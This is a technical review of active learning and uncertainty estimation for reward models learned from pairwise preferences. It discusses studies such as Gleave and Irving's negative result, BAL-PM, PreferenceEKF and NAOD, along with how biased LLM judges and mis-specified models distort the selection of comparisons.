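The filter approximates the logistic curve as a straight line near the current estimate. Suppose the estimate of a gap has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the first item is then labelled as preferred. With a noise variance of 0.25, which is correct for a tie, the filter moves the mean to 0.40 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.89, close to the exact values of 0.41 and 0.91. However, Zhou and Biyik describe the noise variance as set in advance. If it stayed at 0.25 for a pair with a gap of 2, the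 filter would use only about 40% of the information in that label.

### A negative result with summaries

Gleave and Irving tested whether ensembles could reduce the number of comparisons needed to train a reward model for summaries. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

The experiment used 92,858 existing human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, from the TL;DR dataset, and a language model with 417 million parameters. The learner repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label for the one its acquisition function ranked highest, until it had 4,096 labels. The three active acquisition functions were uncertainty sampling, the variance of the predicted probability across the ensemble, and a form of Thompson sampling. This last one picks one ensemble member at random and takes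 the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.

Over five training runs, none of the three significantly outperformed random selection, either on new Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

Gleave and Irving attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to noise in people's judgements. They argue that noise in the summary data varies a lot between comparisons and often outweighs ignorance, so uncertainty sampling picks many comparisons on which people simply disagree. If noise were about the same for every comparison, ranking by total uncertainty would be much like ranking by ignorance.

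Ensemble variance is supposed to leave noise out, so noise does not explain why it failed. Gleave and Irving's explanation is that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pre-trained language model. An ensemble can only reveal errors that its members don't share. If the pre-trained model leads every member to score a confident tone as if it were accuracy, the members will agree and all be wrong. Gleave and Irving see a conflict, because staying close to the pre-trained model lets a reward model learn from few labels but also makes the members similar.

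### Is the estimate, the rule or the pool at fault?

Active learning can fail because the estimate of ignorance is poor, because the acquisition function uses a good estimate badly, or because the comparisons in the pool are all about equally informative. In the last case, no selection rule could do much better than choosing at random. Results that show only how fast the model learns under each rule are not enough to distinguish these causes.

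Gleave and Irving tested the estimate with a synthetic labeler. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew random labels from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on part of the data. Since they knew the true probability for each comparison, they could measure the ensemble's error directly. They defined the error as the extra logarithmic penalty from using the ensemble's prediction instead of the true probability, averaged over comparisons. For a comparison where the true probability is 80% and the ensemble predicts 60%, the extra penalty is 0.09 nats.

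Gleave and Irving then tested whether the ensemble members disagreed most on the comparisons with the largest errors. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. Yet in a separate check against human labels, the reward model's overall probabilities were well calibrated, so a model's total uncertainty can be accurate even when its estimate of how much comes from ignorance is not. Gleave and Irving conclude that poor estimates of ignorance were largely responsible for the failure. They think the acquisition function is unlikely to be the sole cause, because a similar rule had worked for Christiano and colleagues in about three quarters of their robotics and game tasks.

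A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence against the ensemble than it appears. Even a perfect s gives only the typical size of an error, and the actual error for one comparison may be much smaller or larger. If s were exactly right, errors followed a bell curve, and s typically varied between comparisons by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the rank correlation between s and the squared error would be only about 0.4. If s varied by a factor of 3, it would be about 0.7. The low correlation could therefore mean that the estimates are poor, or that the ensemble's ignorance is about the same for most comparisons (the third explanation).

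The same synthetic labeler could separate the three causes more fully:

1. To test the estimate, sort the comparisons into groups by their predicted s and check whether the average squared error in each group matches s². This removes most of the luck in individual errors. If the errors are the right size but s hardly varies, the estimate is sound and has little to distinguish.
2. To test the acquisition function, replace the estimated s with one based on the known errors. If the rule still does no better than random selection, a better estimator will not rescue it.
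3. To test the pool, repeatedly add whichever comparison most improves accuracy on held-out data. This is too expensive for ordinary use, but it shows roughly how much any rule could gain.

Gleave and Irving suggest the last test for future work. It matters because their models had low accuracy. Even after training on all 92,858 TL;DR comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with human labels only 62% of the time, about 12 percentage points more than the 50% expected from guessing. Any difference between two ways of choosing the first 4,096 comparisons would probably be a small part of that gain, and could easily go undetected in five runs.

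### Batches full of near-duplicates

In 2024, Melo and colleagues examined which of the same TL;DR comparisons the learner selected. BALD's batches contained near-duplicates, drawn from a pool with only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or nearly seven comparisons per prompt. A typical BALD batch had only about 70% as many distinct prompts as comparisons.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety to the information gain. It represents each prompt by the language model's internal features and scores it by

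log D − ψ(n + 1)/k,

where D is twice the distance from the prompt to one of its near neighbours in the whole dataset, n is the number of already selected prompts within that neighbour's distance, k is the number of features, and ψ is a function close to the logarithm. A prompt scores highly if it lies in a sparse region and the learner has selected few prompts near it. BAL-PM updates n after every choice within a batch, so the score of a prompt's neighbours falls as soon as the learner picks it. The information gain stays fixed until the model trains again.

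BAL-PM's saving on TL;DR was 33% with a language model of 7 billion parameters and 31% to 33% with models of 70 and 140 billion. BALD alone was no better than random selection at any size. On the news summaries, BALD improved on random selection, but BAL-PM outperformed it as labels accumulated. BAL-PM also outperformed three methods that add variety by choosing comparisons at random with probabilities based on their BALD scores.

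BAL-PM clearly beat random selection on the TL;DR comparisons, so those comparisons are not all equally informative. The result also shows that a better selection rule can help without a better estimate of ignorance. BAL-PM used an ensemble of heads on one frozen language model, so the ensemble's members had even more in common than Gleave and Irving's did.

It is harder to tell how much the estimate of ignorance contributed. Melo and colleagues removed each term in turn and report that both mattered. But the variety term uses no labels, and random selection repeats prompts. If every prompt had the same number of comparisons, 14,000 random picks would cover only about two thirds of the prompts. Some of BAL-PM's lead therefore comes from covering the prompts sooner, which a learner could do without estimating its own ignorance.

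Redundancy also explains Gleave and Irving's result less well than it explains BALD's failure in this experiment. Their learner chose each comparison from 16 random candidates, which limited how many near-duplicates it could collect. Poor estimates and the small room for improvement remain more plausible explanations for their result.

Melo and colleagues warn that the variety term could favour nonsensical prompts if the language model scatters them across its feature space, because each would look different from everything the learner had already selected.

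### When BALD collapsed

In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (May 2026) reported a much worse failure of BALD. The task was to assign one of 28 emotions to each Reddit comment, so the labels were categories instead of comparisons. They froze a language model and trained a final layer with a sampling method that produces 30 versions of the layer's weights. The learner requested 500 labels in each of 20 rounds. The table shows the accuracy at the end of three runs.

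| Rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 46.1% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Random selection | 45.6% | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| BALD | 29.7% | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Inoshita and Ueno blame the selection rule. They argue that BALD concentrated on emotions that are rare in the data because nothing in it encouraged variety within a batch. Their explanation is supported by the fact that the same kind of posterior was useful for another task. When they used its estimate of ignorance to flag wrong answers, the estimate was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 64% of the time, compared with 54% for dropout and 53% for an ensemble, which are both little better than chance.

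Errors in the estimate could still explain part of the collapse. After training on the full dataset, roughly halving the layer's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) improved its calibration. That suggests the sampled layers were too confident, in which case BALD subtracted too little noise. Running BALD one label at a time, or adding a term for variety, would show how much of the collapse came from selecting labels in batches. Inoshita and Ueno leave class-balanced batch methods for future work.

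The explanation based on rare emotions does not transfer directly to preference models. Swapping the two answers in a comparison reverses its label, so neither "first" nor "second" is a rare category. The nearest equivalent is a pool with a few unusual kinds of prompt that a batch could concentrate on. The study is a strong warning about choosing large batches by BALD, but it doesn't show how often a preference learner would collapse in this way.

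### Does the choice of estimator matter?

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compared four uncertainty estimators: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of adapters, dropout, and the Laplace approximation on a final layer. It trained them on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The paper counts a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two answers' scores do not overlap.

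The language model's size and earlier training affected the results most. The Laplace approximation did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. Both methods rely on fixed features, so they improved greatly when the starting model was already a reward model. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than dropout and the ensemble of adapters, which can adjust the features during training. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

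The ranking behind these findings mixes the quality of the uncertainty estimate with plain accuracy. If w is the share of correct predictions, C the share that are confident and correct, and F the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, and its intervals overlap for half of its wrong predictions but only a tenth of its correct ones. A second model is right 95% of the time, and its intervals never overlap, so all its predictions count as confident. The first model scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.78, although the second would be useless for choosing comparisons by ignorance. *RewardUQ* limited calibration error when choosing each estimator's settings, but a well-calibrated model can still lack any estimate of its ignorance.

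*RewardUQ* did not test active learning, so its rankings show only which models might suit it. The advice to start from a reward model also applies only if a relevant one exists. The reward models *RewardUQ* used had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, and someone collecting the first few thousand comparisons in a new field may have no similar model to start from.

Zhou and Biyik did test estimators in active learning, and their design comes closer to separating the effect of the uncertainty estimate from the effect of the rule for choosing comparisons. They ran PreferenceEKF and four other estimators (an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and a sampling method for the last layer) on 12 simulated control tasks. Each learner could request 60 labels, which a program generated with Bradley–Terry noise. They repeated the experiment with three acquisition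 functions: information gain, disagreement and entropy.

The selection rule affects how well active selection works, even when the uncertainty estimate stays the same. Of the three rules, only information gain matched or beat random selection with all five estimators. Disagreement did better than information gain in earlier experiments by Shin and colleagues, but their labels contained no noise to subtract.

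When information gain was used to choose comparisons, PreferenceEKF predicted new labels at least as well as the other four methods on average. It remained the best when every method used only five sampled models, so its advantage did not come only from drawing more samples. But PreferenceEKF also matched or beat the others when all of them learned from random comparisons, so part of its lead must come from learning more from each label.

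It was also about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the sampling method, mainly because it processes each label only once. In a smaller test of calibration, with one task and three runs, its predicted probabilities had the lowest calibration error of the five. The ensemble did slightly better on the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

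The faster learning made little difference to the controllers that Zhou and Biyik trained from the reward models. Controllers from all five methods performed similarly, either as well as controllers trained on the true reward or slightly worse. If the aim is a good controller, a modest improvement in predicting labels may not help much.

None of the methods predicted labels well when the answers came from a crowd. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in people's preferences, which a posterior with a single peak cannot represent. But the other estimators failed too. A more flexible posterior might not be enough, because differences in taste are noise to a model whose input doesn't identify who is answering.

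Most of these networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. PreferenceEKF slowed down much less than the ensemble or dropout as Zhou and Biyik enlarged the networks, but they say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models the size of modern language models. A subspace of 200 directions can represent only the uncertainty along those directions, so in a very large model the estimate of s could miss important uncertainty that lies outside them.

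### Asking a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues use a reward model's ignorance to decide which comparisons it should hand off, rather than which ones it should learn from. Their system trains a chatbot by comparing its answers. The reward model is fast and handles most of the comparisons. The rest go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons step by step before judging, which would be too slow to use for every comparison.

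They estimate ignorance by distance from the training data. The fast model turns each pair of answers into features and passes them through a layer that approximates a Gaussian process. A constraint on the network's layers helps to keep unlike inputs apart. The calculation is the Laplace formula again, this time with the Fisher weights included. From the variance it gives, v, the system computes

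u = √(1 + cv),

where c is a constant. It divides the estimated reward gap by u, which moves the prediction towards 50% for unfamiliar pairs, and consults the judge if u exceeds a threshold.

Xu and colleagues trained the fast model on 6,766 human comparisons. They then used two benchmarks with known correct answers to compare the rule for choosing which comparisons go to the judge with sending the same number at random.

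| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by u | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the judge, the fast model scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. The judge alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. The judge took longer on comparisons with a high u, which suggests that they were harder, but choosing by u still saved time. On RewardBench, choosing by u reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random choice took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

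The benefit for the trained chatbot was smaller. When about 18% of comparisons went to the judge, the chatbot won 29.8% of its contests on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.5% when those comparisons were chosen at random and 28.1% without the judge. When fewer comparisons went to the judge, random choice did slightly better on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

These results suggest that the estimate is useful, because the fast model tended to be wrong more often on comparisons with a larger u. They are weaker evidence that the estimate separates ignorance from noise. Xu and colleagues argue that a judge can help with ignorance but not with comparisons on which people truly disagree. The two benchmarks contain few such comparisons, since each comparison has an answer that counts as correct. Sending near-ties to the judge might work almost as well, and beating random choice does not rule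 this out. In the study of emotions, total entropy was better than ignorance at flagging wrong answers. It ranked a wrong answer above a right one 70% of the time, compared with 64% for ignorance.

Finding mistakes is also easier than finding useful labels. To improve a single verdict, the system only has to notice that its own prediction is unreliable, but to learn efficiently it needs comparisons whose labels will also improve its other predictions. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judge's verdicts to the reward model's training data, which would turn their system into a full active learner, but they did not test this.

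## What if the source of the labels is biased?

Suppose a company wants its reward model to predict what users prefer, but collects the labels from a language model because human labels cost more. For one question, users prefer a short, correct answer to a long, padded one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The language model rates quality as users do, but it also adds 3 to the score of the longer answer, so the gap becomes 2 in favour of the padded answer, and the model picks that answer 88% of the time.

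With enough of these labels, every plausible setting of the reward model's parameters will predict 88% for the padded answer. The entropy split then gives 0.53 bits of noise and no ignorance. Users' own labels would have 0.84 bits of noise, so the judge looks more reliable. Repeating the comparison strengthens that impression, because two labels from the judge agree 79% of the time, while two from users agree only 61% of the time. But the reward model's average logarithmic penalty for predicting users' choices on this pair is 1.59 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 nats it would get by predicting 50%.

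Oracle bias is a systematic difference between the answers of whoever labels the comparisons (the oracle) and the preferences the model should learn. Separating noise from ignorance doesn't reveal this bias, because both describe how well a model can predict further labels from the same source. Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge would not catch the resulting mistake either, because the model isn't uncertain about it.

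Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller can see a way to reduce it. Trusted labels, meaning labels from the people whose preferences matter, can reduce the error from a judge's bias. So can known structure, such as the knowledge that users don't care which answer appears first on the screen. More labels from the same judge cannot. If users add 0.5 to the longer answer's score and the judge adds 3.5, the judge's labels alone show only the 3.5, not how much of it users share.

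### Models of a biased judge

The simplest model adds a bias term to the reward gap. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, write X for the difference between two answers in the features that matter to people, and θ for the weights people give those features. A person prefers the first answer with probability σ(Xᵀθ), and a judge prefers it with probability

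σ(Xᵀθ + Wᵀa).

Here W lists the features that the judge responds to differently from people, and a gives the strength of each response. If the padded answer comes first in the example above, Xᵀθ is −1, W is 1 (one unit of extra length) and a is 3.

The same term can represent many other faults. For a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, W is 1 in every comparison. In robotics, the 2021 benchmark B-Pref includes a simulated teacher that deliberately gives more weight to the end of a movement than to its start. Suppose movement A earns 3 in its first half and 1 in its second, while B earns 1 and then 2. A is better by 1 in total, so an unbiased teacher would choose it 73% of the time. A teacher that gives the first half a quarter of its value scores A at 1.75 and B at 2.25, and chooses B 62% of the time. In the formula, W is the difference between the first halves, which is 2, and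 a is −0.75, so the bias term is −1.5 and changes the gap from 1 to −0.5.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models bias as a distortion of the rewards themselves. Earlier models of human ratings add a separate constant to each item's reward, which can make a worse item look better no matter how many ratings people give. Ji and colleagues consider this unrealistic and assume that a person's bias stretches or compresses the scale but keeps the items in the right order on average. In their biased Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the first item with probability σ(h(r₁) − h(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards and h is the distortion.

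One of their examples is h(r) = r², for rewards between 0 and 1. It represents people with extreme standards, who mark mediocre items down more than excellent ones. Items with true rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then appear 0.03 apart, while items with true rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 appear 0.19 apart. Ordering the first pair correctly takes about 40 times as many labels as ordering the second, although the true gaps are equal.

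With enough labels, a learner still gets every pair in the right order, so this distortion does no lasting harm to a ranking. But it can mislead a policy that has to average over outcomes. A certain reward of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. Squaring the rewards lowers the certain one to 0.36 but leaves the gamble's average at 0.5, so the policy would choose the gamble.

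Ji and colleagues use the model to ask whether comparisons protect against bias better than ratings do. Comparisons are clearly better if they are unbiased and ratings are not. With the squared distortion, the loss from acting on ratings can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4) in the number of labels n, so halving it can take 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for unbiased comparisons. This advantage disappears when the same distortion affects both. In a simple problem with two options and normally distributed rating noise, ratings identify the better option with fewer labels whenever the noise variance is 4 or less.

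They infer that comparisons work well in practice because people's comparisons contain less bias. This is a plausible explanation for the success of preference models, but not a measurement of bias. It also doesn't cover language models used as judges, and the judge that rewards padding violates the assumption that bias preserves the order.

### How much information is left

When a learner has to estimate the bias as well as the preferences, each label from the judge provides less information about the preferences. Suppose each comparison has one quality feature, x, and one bias feature, w, and that t = p(1 − p) is the variance of its label. Three sums over the comparisons describe the Fisher information:

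- A = Σtx² is the information about θ if the learner already knows a.
- D = Σtw² is the information about a if the learner already knows θ.
- C = Σtxw measures how closely x and w vary together.

Any part of x that is proportional to w is useless for estimating θ, because changing a would affect the labels in the same way. To find what is left, subtract from each x the multiple of w that matches it most closely. For a multiple b, the remaining information is

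Σt(x − bw)² = A − 2bC + b²D.

This is smallest when b = C/D, which leaves A − C²/D. With several features, A, C and D become matrices, and the information left about θ is

A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ.

Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons the first answer is better by one unit of quality, so x = 1, and the label has a variance of 0.25. Let w be +1 when the better answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| Pairs with w = +1 and −1 | A | C | D | Information left | Standard error of θ |
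|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 90 and 10 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 100 and 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | No estimate |

In the middle row, 90 labels measure θ + a and 10 measure θ − a. The learner has to average the results from the two groups to cancel a, so the group of 10 limits the precision of the estimate. In the last row, all 100 labels measure θ + a, and more labels of the same kind could not separate quality from length.

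A selection rule based only on A would rate the three sets of comparisons as equally good, and it can choose much worse comparisons than a rule that allows for the bias. One of Du and colleagues' examples has two types of comparison, type 1 with x = 4 and w = 2, and type 2 with x = 2 and w = −4. At a label variance of 0.25, a type 1 label appears to provide 4 units of information about θ and a type 2 label only 1. A rule that maximises A therefore requests only type 1 comparisons, which reveal the sum 4θ + 2a but leave θ unknown. Taking a third of the labels from type 2 yields 2.8 units of information about θ per label.

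Prior knowledge of the bias also helps. If the learner believes that a is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, this belief adds 1/0.2² = 25 to D. In the last row of the table, the number of units remaining then rises from 0 to 25 − 25²/50 = 12.5.

But the learner's belief about the bias has to be right. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, study learners that estimate some parameters while accounting for others that are not of interest, called nuisance parameters. The judge's bias is a nuisance parameter. If the learner assumes too small a bias, it will attribute the effects of the bias to θ.

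Suppose the learner's initial estimate of θ is exactly right, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner expects a to be within about 0.2 of zero, but a is really 1. After a very large number of labels with x = w = 1, the estimate is wrong by 0.96, yet its standard deviation has fallen to 0.20. The learner would have done better to ignore the labels, because they reduced its uncertainty while making its estimate less accurate.

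Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference. It was common in their simulations, and it can happen even when the form of the model is correct. They prove that in extreme cases no finite amount of data is enough to recover from it. The expected information gain cannot reveal the problem, because the learner calculates it from its own beliefs and it can never be negative. The remedy is to use some of the labels to learn the bias, which leaves fewer for learning the preferences.

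### How selection can expose a bias

A bias that does little harm in a random sample of comparisons may do much more in one that a learner selects, partly because near-ties are the easiest comparisons to reverse. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the longer answer's score, and the true gaps between longer and shorter answers in the pool are spread evenly from −3 to 3. The bias changes the favourite only where the true gap lies between −0.5 and 0, which is 8% of the pool. If the learner requests only pairs with gaps between −1 and 1, the share rises to 25%.

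Selection can also upset a balance between errors. Du and colleagues give an example in which people are indifferent between all the answers, so the true θ is 0, but the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. In three types of comparison, the first answer has 3 units more of some feature than the second, 2 units more, or 1 unit less. Each label pushes the estimate of θ by an average of

(judge's probability − people's probability) × x,

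which is 0.3, 0.2 or −0.1 for the three types.

If the types make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the pool, these pushes cancel. A learner that samples at random will correctly estimate θ as 0, even though every prediction about the judge's labels is inaccurate. If the learner requests equal numbers of each type, the average push is 0.13, and the estimate settles at about 0.115. Further labels only reduce the learner's uncertainty about this value. Rules based on Fisher information favour large feature differences, so they tend to change the mix in this harmful direction.

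Checking the judge against people beforehand does not rule out bias in the labels a learner requests. For example, among all the pairs where a judge gives the first answer a 70% chance, people might choose that answer 80% of the time in half of the pairs and 60% in the other half. The judge is calibrated on average for these pairs, but a learner that selects mostly from the second half will receive labels that overstate people's preference for the first answer by nearly 10 points.

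The sum C determines both how much information the learner loses and how strongly the estimate of θ responds to a small change in the bias. Balancing the comparisons so that x and w are unrelated therefore preserves information if the learner models the bias, and limits the error the bias causes in the estimate if it doesn't.

The harm from a biased judge also depends on the policy. If all of a chatbot's drafts are about the same length, a wrong weight on length hardly affects which draft it sends. It is therefore hard to say in general whether comparing the current policy's own answers reduces the harm. Those answers tend to be close in quality, so a bias changes the result of more comparisons. But they may also be close in length, so a length bias has less effect, at least until training on the biased reward pushes the policy towards longer answers.

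### When the model has no term for the bias

Most reward models have no bias term, so no setting of their parameters can describe the data from a biased judge. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a learner whose model has the wrong form chooses its data by information gain.

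For example, suppose a learner fits a straight line to y = x² for x between 0 and 10. If the relationship were linear, measurements at the two ends would be the most informative, so the learner measures only at 0 and 10. Its line predicts 50 at the midpoint, where the true value is 25. A line fitted to points from the whole range predicts 33 there, and its mean squared error is one sixth as large. The extra error from learning on an unrepresentative selection is called active-learning bias, and more measurements at the two ends will not remove it.

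Sloman and colleagues compared selection by information gain with random selection in 1,000 simulated experiments with noisy measurements. Information gain reached the same accuracy sooner when the true relationship was quadratic and the model allowed for that, but it led to worse final predictions than random selection when the model allowed only a straight line. The gap was larger in experiments where even the best straight line fitted the truth poorly.

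When the test was repeated with preferences, simulated people chose whether to accept a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10, and the learner picked its questions from 200 gambles. The learner modeled their choices with expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, the learner learned faster with information gain than with random selection and reached the same accuracy. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which better describes how people handle risk, information gain did systematically worse than random selection over 100 questions. No real people took part, but the result matters for preference learning because the learner made the ordinary mistake of using a standard theory that leaves out some regularities in people's choices.

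Assuming that the answers were noisier than they really were reduced the bias in both settings. The assumption might have helped by leading the learner to choose better questions or by making the fitted model less confident. To find out which, Sloman and colleagues went back to straight lines and curves, selected the measurements under the original noise assumption, and then fitted the model under the higher-noise assumption. The bias fell by almost the same amount as before, so nearly all the benefit came from wider, less confident predictions.

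Less confident predictions reduce the penalty for an error without correcting it. If people choose an item 60% of the time, a model that predicts 99% has an average logarithmic penalty of 1.85, while one that predicts 80% has a penalty of 0.78. Both models overstate people's preference, and a policy that always picks the item with the higher score would make the same choice with either.

Assuming a less reliable judge may not make an ordinary reward model's predictions less confident. The assumption lowers β, but training can cancel the change by scaling up the rewards, unless a prior or penalty limits their size. An assumed share of random answers is harder to cancel. If the model treats 20% of the labels as random, it can't give either item more than a 90% chance of being chosen.

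Sloman and colleagues point out that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions a learner can draw from limited data. They also recommend testing whether the model has the right form and adding exploratory questions that the selection rule would not have chosen.

### Choosing comparisons for a biased judge

Du and colleagues, whose preprint dates from September 2026, build the bias into the selection rule. They call their method nuisance-adjusted optimal design, or NAOD. It works in four steps:

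1. Use past comparisons that both people and the judge have labeled to learn the features X and the bias features W.
2. For each candidate comparison, calculate how much Fisher information a label from the judge would provide about θ and a.
3. Choose the batch that minimises ½ tr(G·I⁻¹), where I is the information left about θ after allowing for the bias. I⁻¹ contains the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, and G gives more importance to errors that would change the policy.
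4. Collect the judge's labels for the batch, add some trusted human labels, and estimate θ and a together.

To find the batch, the method first allows fractional choices, such as 0.7 of one comparison and 0.3 of another, which makes the best solution easy to calculate. It then rounds these to whole comparisons and makes any swaps that improve the result.

The most informative baseline in the experiments is Target-info, which uses the same features, labels, policy weights and final estimator. It differs only in step 3, where it uses A instead of the information left. Any difference in the results must therefore come from which comparisons each rule requests.

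The main test used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Seventeen language models served as judges. Each rule selected 256, 512 or 1,024 labels from a judge and also received 32 to 512 human labels. Du and colleagues repeated every combination on 15 random splits of the data. They measured proxy regret, how much worse a policy does if it relies on the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to a separate set of human labels. They also measured how often the learned reward predicted people's votes on new comparisons.

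| Rule for choosing the judge's labels | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random selection | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Target-info | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD's proxy regret was 29.1% lower than Target-info's, and its average was lower in 14 of the 15 divisions. NAOD also beat D-optimality by 18.9%, though it had no lead with the largest judge budget and at least 256 human labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than random selection.

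The pattern across judges supports bias as the explanation. A learner that has to estimate the bias can lose information about the weights, and Du and colleagues calculated the largest share lost for any combination of weights. This share is 64% in the earlier example with 90 and 10 pairs. It averaged 70% for the comparisons that Target-info selected and 29% for those that NAOD selected. NAOD had lower regret than Target-info for 15 of the 17 judges, and its three largest gains were for judges where Target-info's share was above 95%.

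The practical benefit is less certain. NAOD predicted people's votes only 0.06 percentage points more accurately than Target-info. Du and colleagues note that accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, but the logarithmic penalty also fell only slightly, from 0.6705 to 0.6699. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.693. The judges were open models from 2023 and 2024, and the gains were largest for some of the weakest, so the method may help less with a stronger judge.

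The experiment also doesn't show that a new project would save human labels. Learning the features and the bias took 8,575 comparisons with human labels, which Du and colleagues don't count in the budgets. The same comparisons supplied the reference reward, so a model fitted to them in the same way would have had a proxy regret of zero. The method makes more sense if a team can learn a judge's bias once and reuse that knowledge on many later tasks, which the study did not test.

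Adding only human labels made the model worse than adding none. The update replaced the 128 labels behind the starting estimate with as few as 32 new ones, which probably explains the poor result. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge's labels are better than people's.

### When the model of the bias is poor

NAOD can do worse than Target-info if it has learned the bias features from too few comparisons. Du and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 960 labels from the judge and 960 trusted labels. They learned the bias features from past comparisons that a person and the judge had each labeled once, and varied the number of these comparisons. The differences are in policy loss multiplied by the number of judge labels.

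| Past comparisons | NAOD's loss minus Target-info's |
|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 |
| 480 | +0.77 |
| 960 | −0.04 (no clear difference) |
| 1,920 | −0.45 |

When both rules were given the exact bias features, the loss was 0.44 for NAOD and 1.16 for Target-info. NAOD relies on comparisons that seem to separate preference from bias. If its bias features are wrong, those comparisons don't fully separate the two, and some of the judge's bias ends up in the estimate of θ. The Chatbot Arena experiment had at least eight past comparisons for every label requested from a judge, so it tested the method where this problem should be mild.

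The loss also depends on how many bias features the model has. In another simulation, the judge's only bias was to pick the first answer 60% of the time when people would have been evenly split. With one bias feature, which was correct, the loss was 0.70. Adding a feature that the model didn't need raised it only to 0.76. Giving every type of comparison its own bias raised it to 4.0, the same as using the trusted labels alone, because bias could then account for anything in the judge's labels. With no bias feature, the loss was 27.6, even though the formula that predicts the loss from the Fisher information gave 0.39, the lowest prediction for any of the four models.

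### Simpler safeguards

An easy remedy for position bias is to show each answer first half the time. This makes w equal to +1 and −1 equally often for each kind of answer, as in the first row of the earlier table, so the learner loses no information. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1 in log-odds and the judge adds 2 to whichever comes first. The judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average, 61%, is above half but understates the gap, since an unbiased judge would pick the better answer 73% of the time. A model with a position term recovers the gap, because the log-odds for the two orders, 3 and −1, average to 1.

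Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for length bias, because order doesn't change an answer's length. The learner can instead choose pairs so that length is unrelated to the other features. This is possible only if the pool contains enough short, good answers and long, bad ones.

A learner can also use known structure by asking control questions, such as showing a judge the same answer twice. These give no information about people's preferences, but because x is 0, any departure from 50% directly measures position bias. If all 100 comparisons in the earlier example have w = +1, the learner has no information about θ. Adding 100 control questions with x = 0 and w = 1 raises D from 25 to 50 and leaves C unchanged, so the information about θ rises from 0 to 12.5 units. For length, the controls could be pairs with the same content and different amounts of padding, provided that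 users are indifferent to padding.

Detecting other biases requires human labels. In an audit, people label a random sample of the comparisons the model will be used on, and the auditor checks the model's predictions against their labels. To test for length bias, the auditor records 1 if people chose the longer answer and 0 if they didn't, subtracts the model's predicted probability that they would choose it, and averages the differences. With 200 labels, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an average error of 10 points but not one of 2 or 3. The audit also tests only for biases that someone thinks to check.

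Detecting both active-learning bias and the judge's own bias requires human labels on random comparisons. The judge's labels on random comparisons can reveal active-learning bias, because they show whether the model predicts the judge well outside the selected pairs, but they can't reveal the judge's own bias. Human labels on the selected pairs can reveal the judge's bias there, but not how well the model does elsewhere.

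The team can also train on trusted labels. In the example with 90 and 10 pairs, the judge's labels provide 9 units of information about θ. Each trusted label of the same kind adds 0.25 units, so reaching 25 units would take 64 of them. Replacing 40 of the 90 pairs with pairs in which the better answer is shorter would also reach 25, without any human labels. When no such pairs exist and no controls are possible, only trusted labels provide information about θ, however cheap the judge's labels are.

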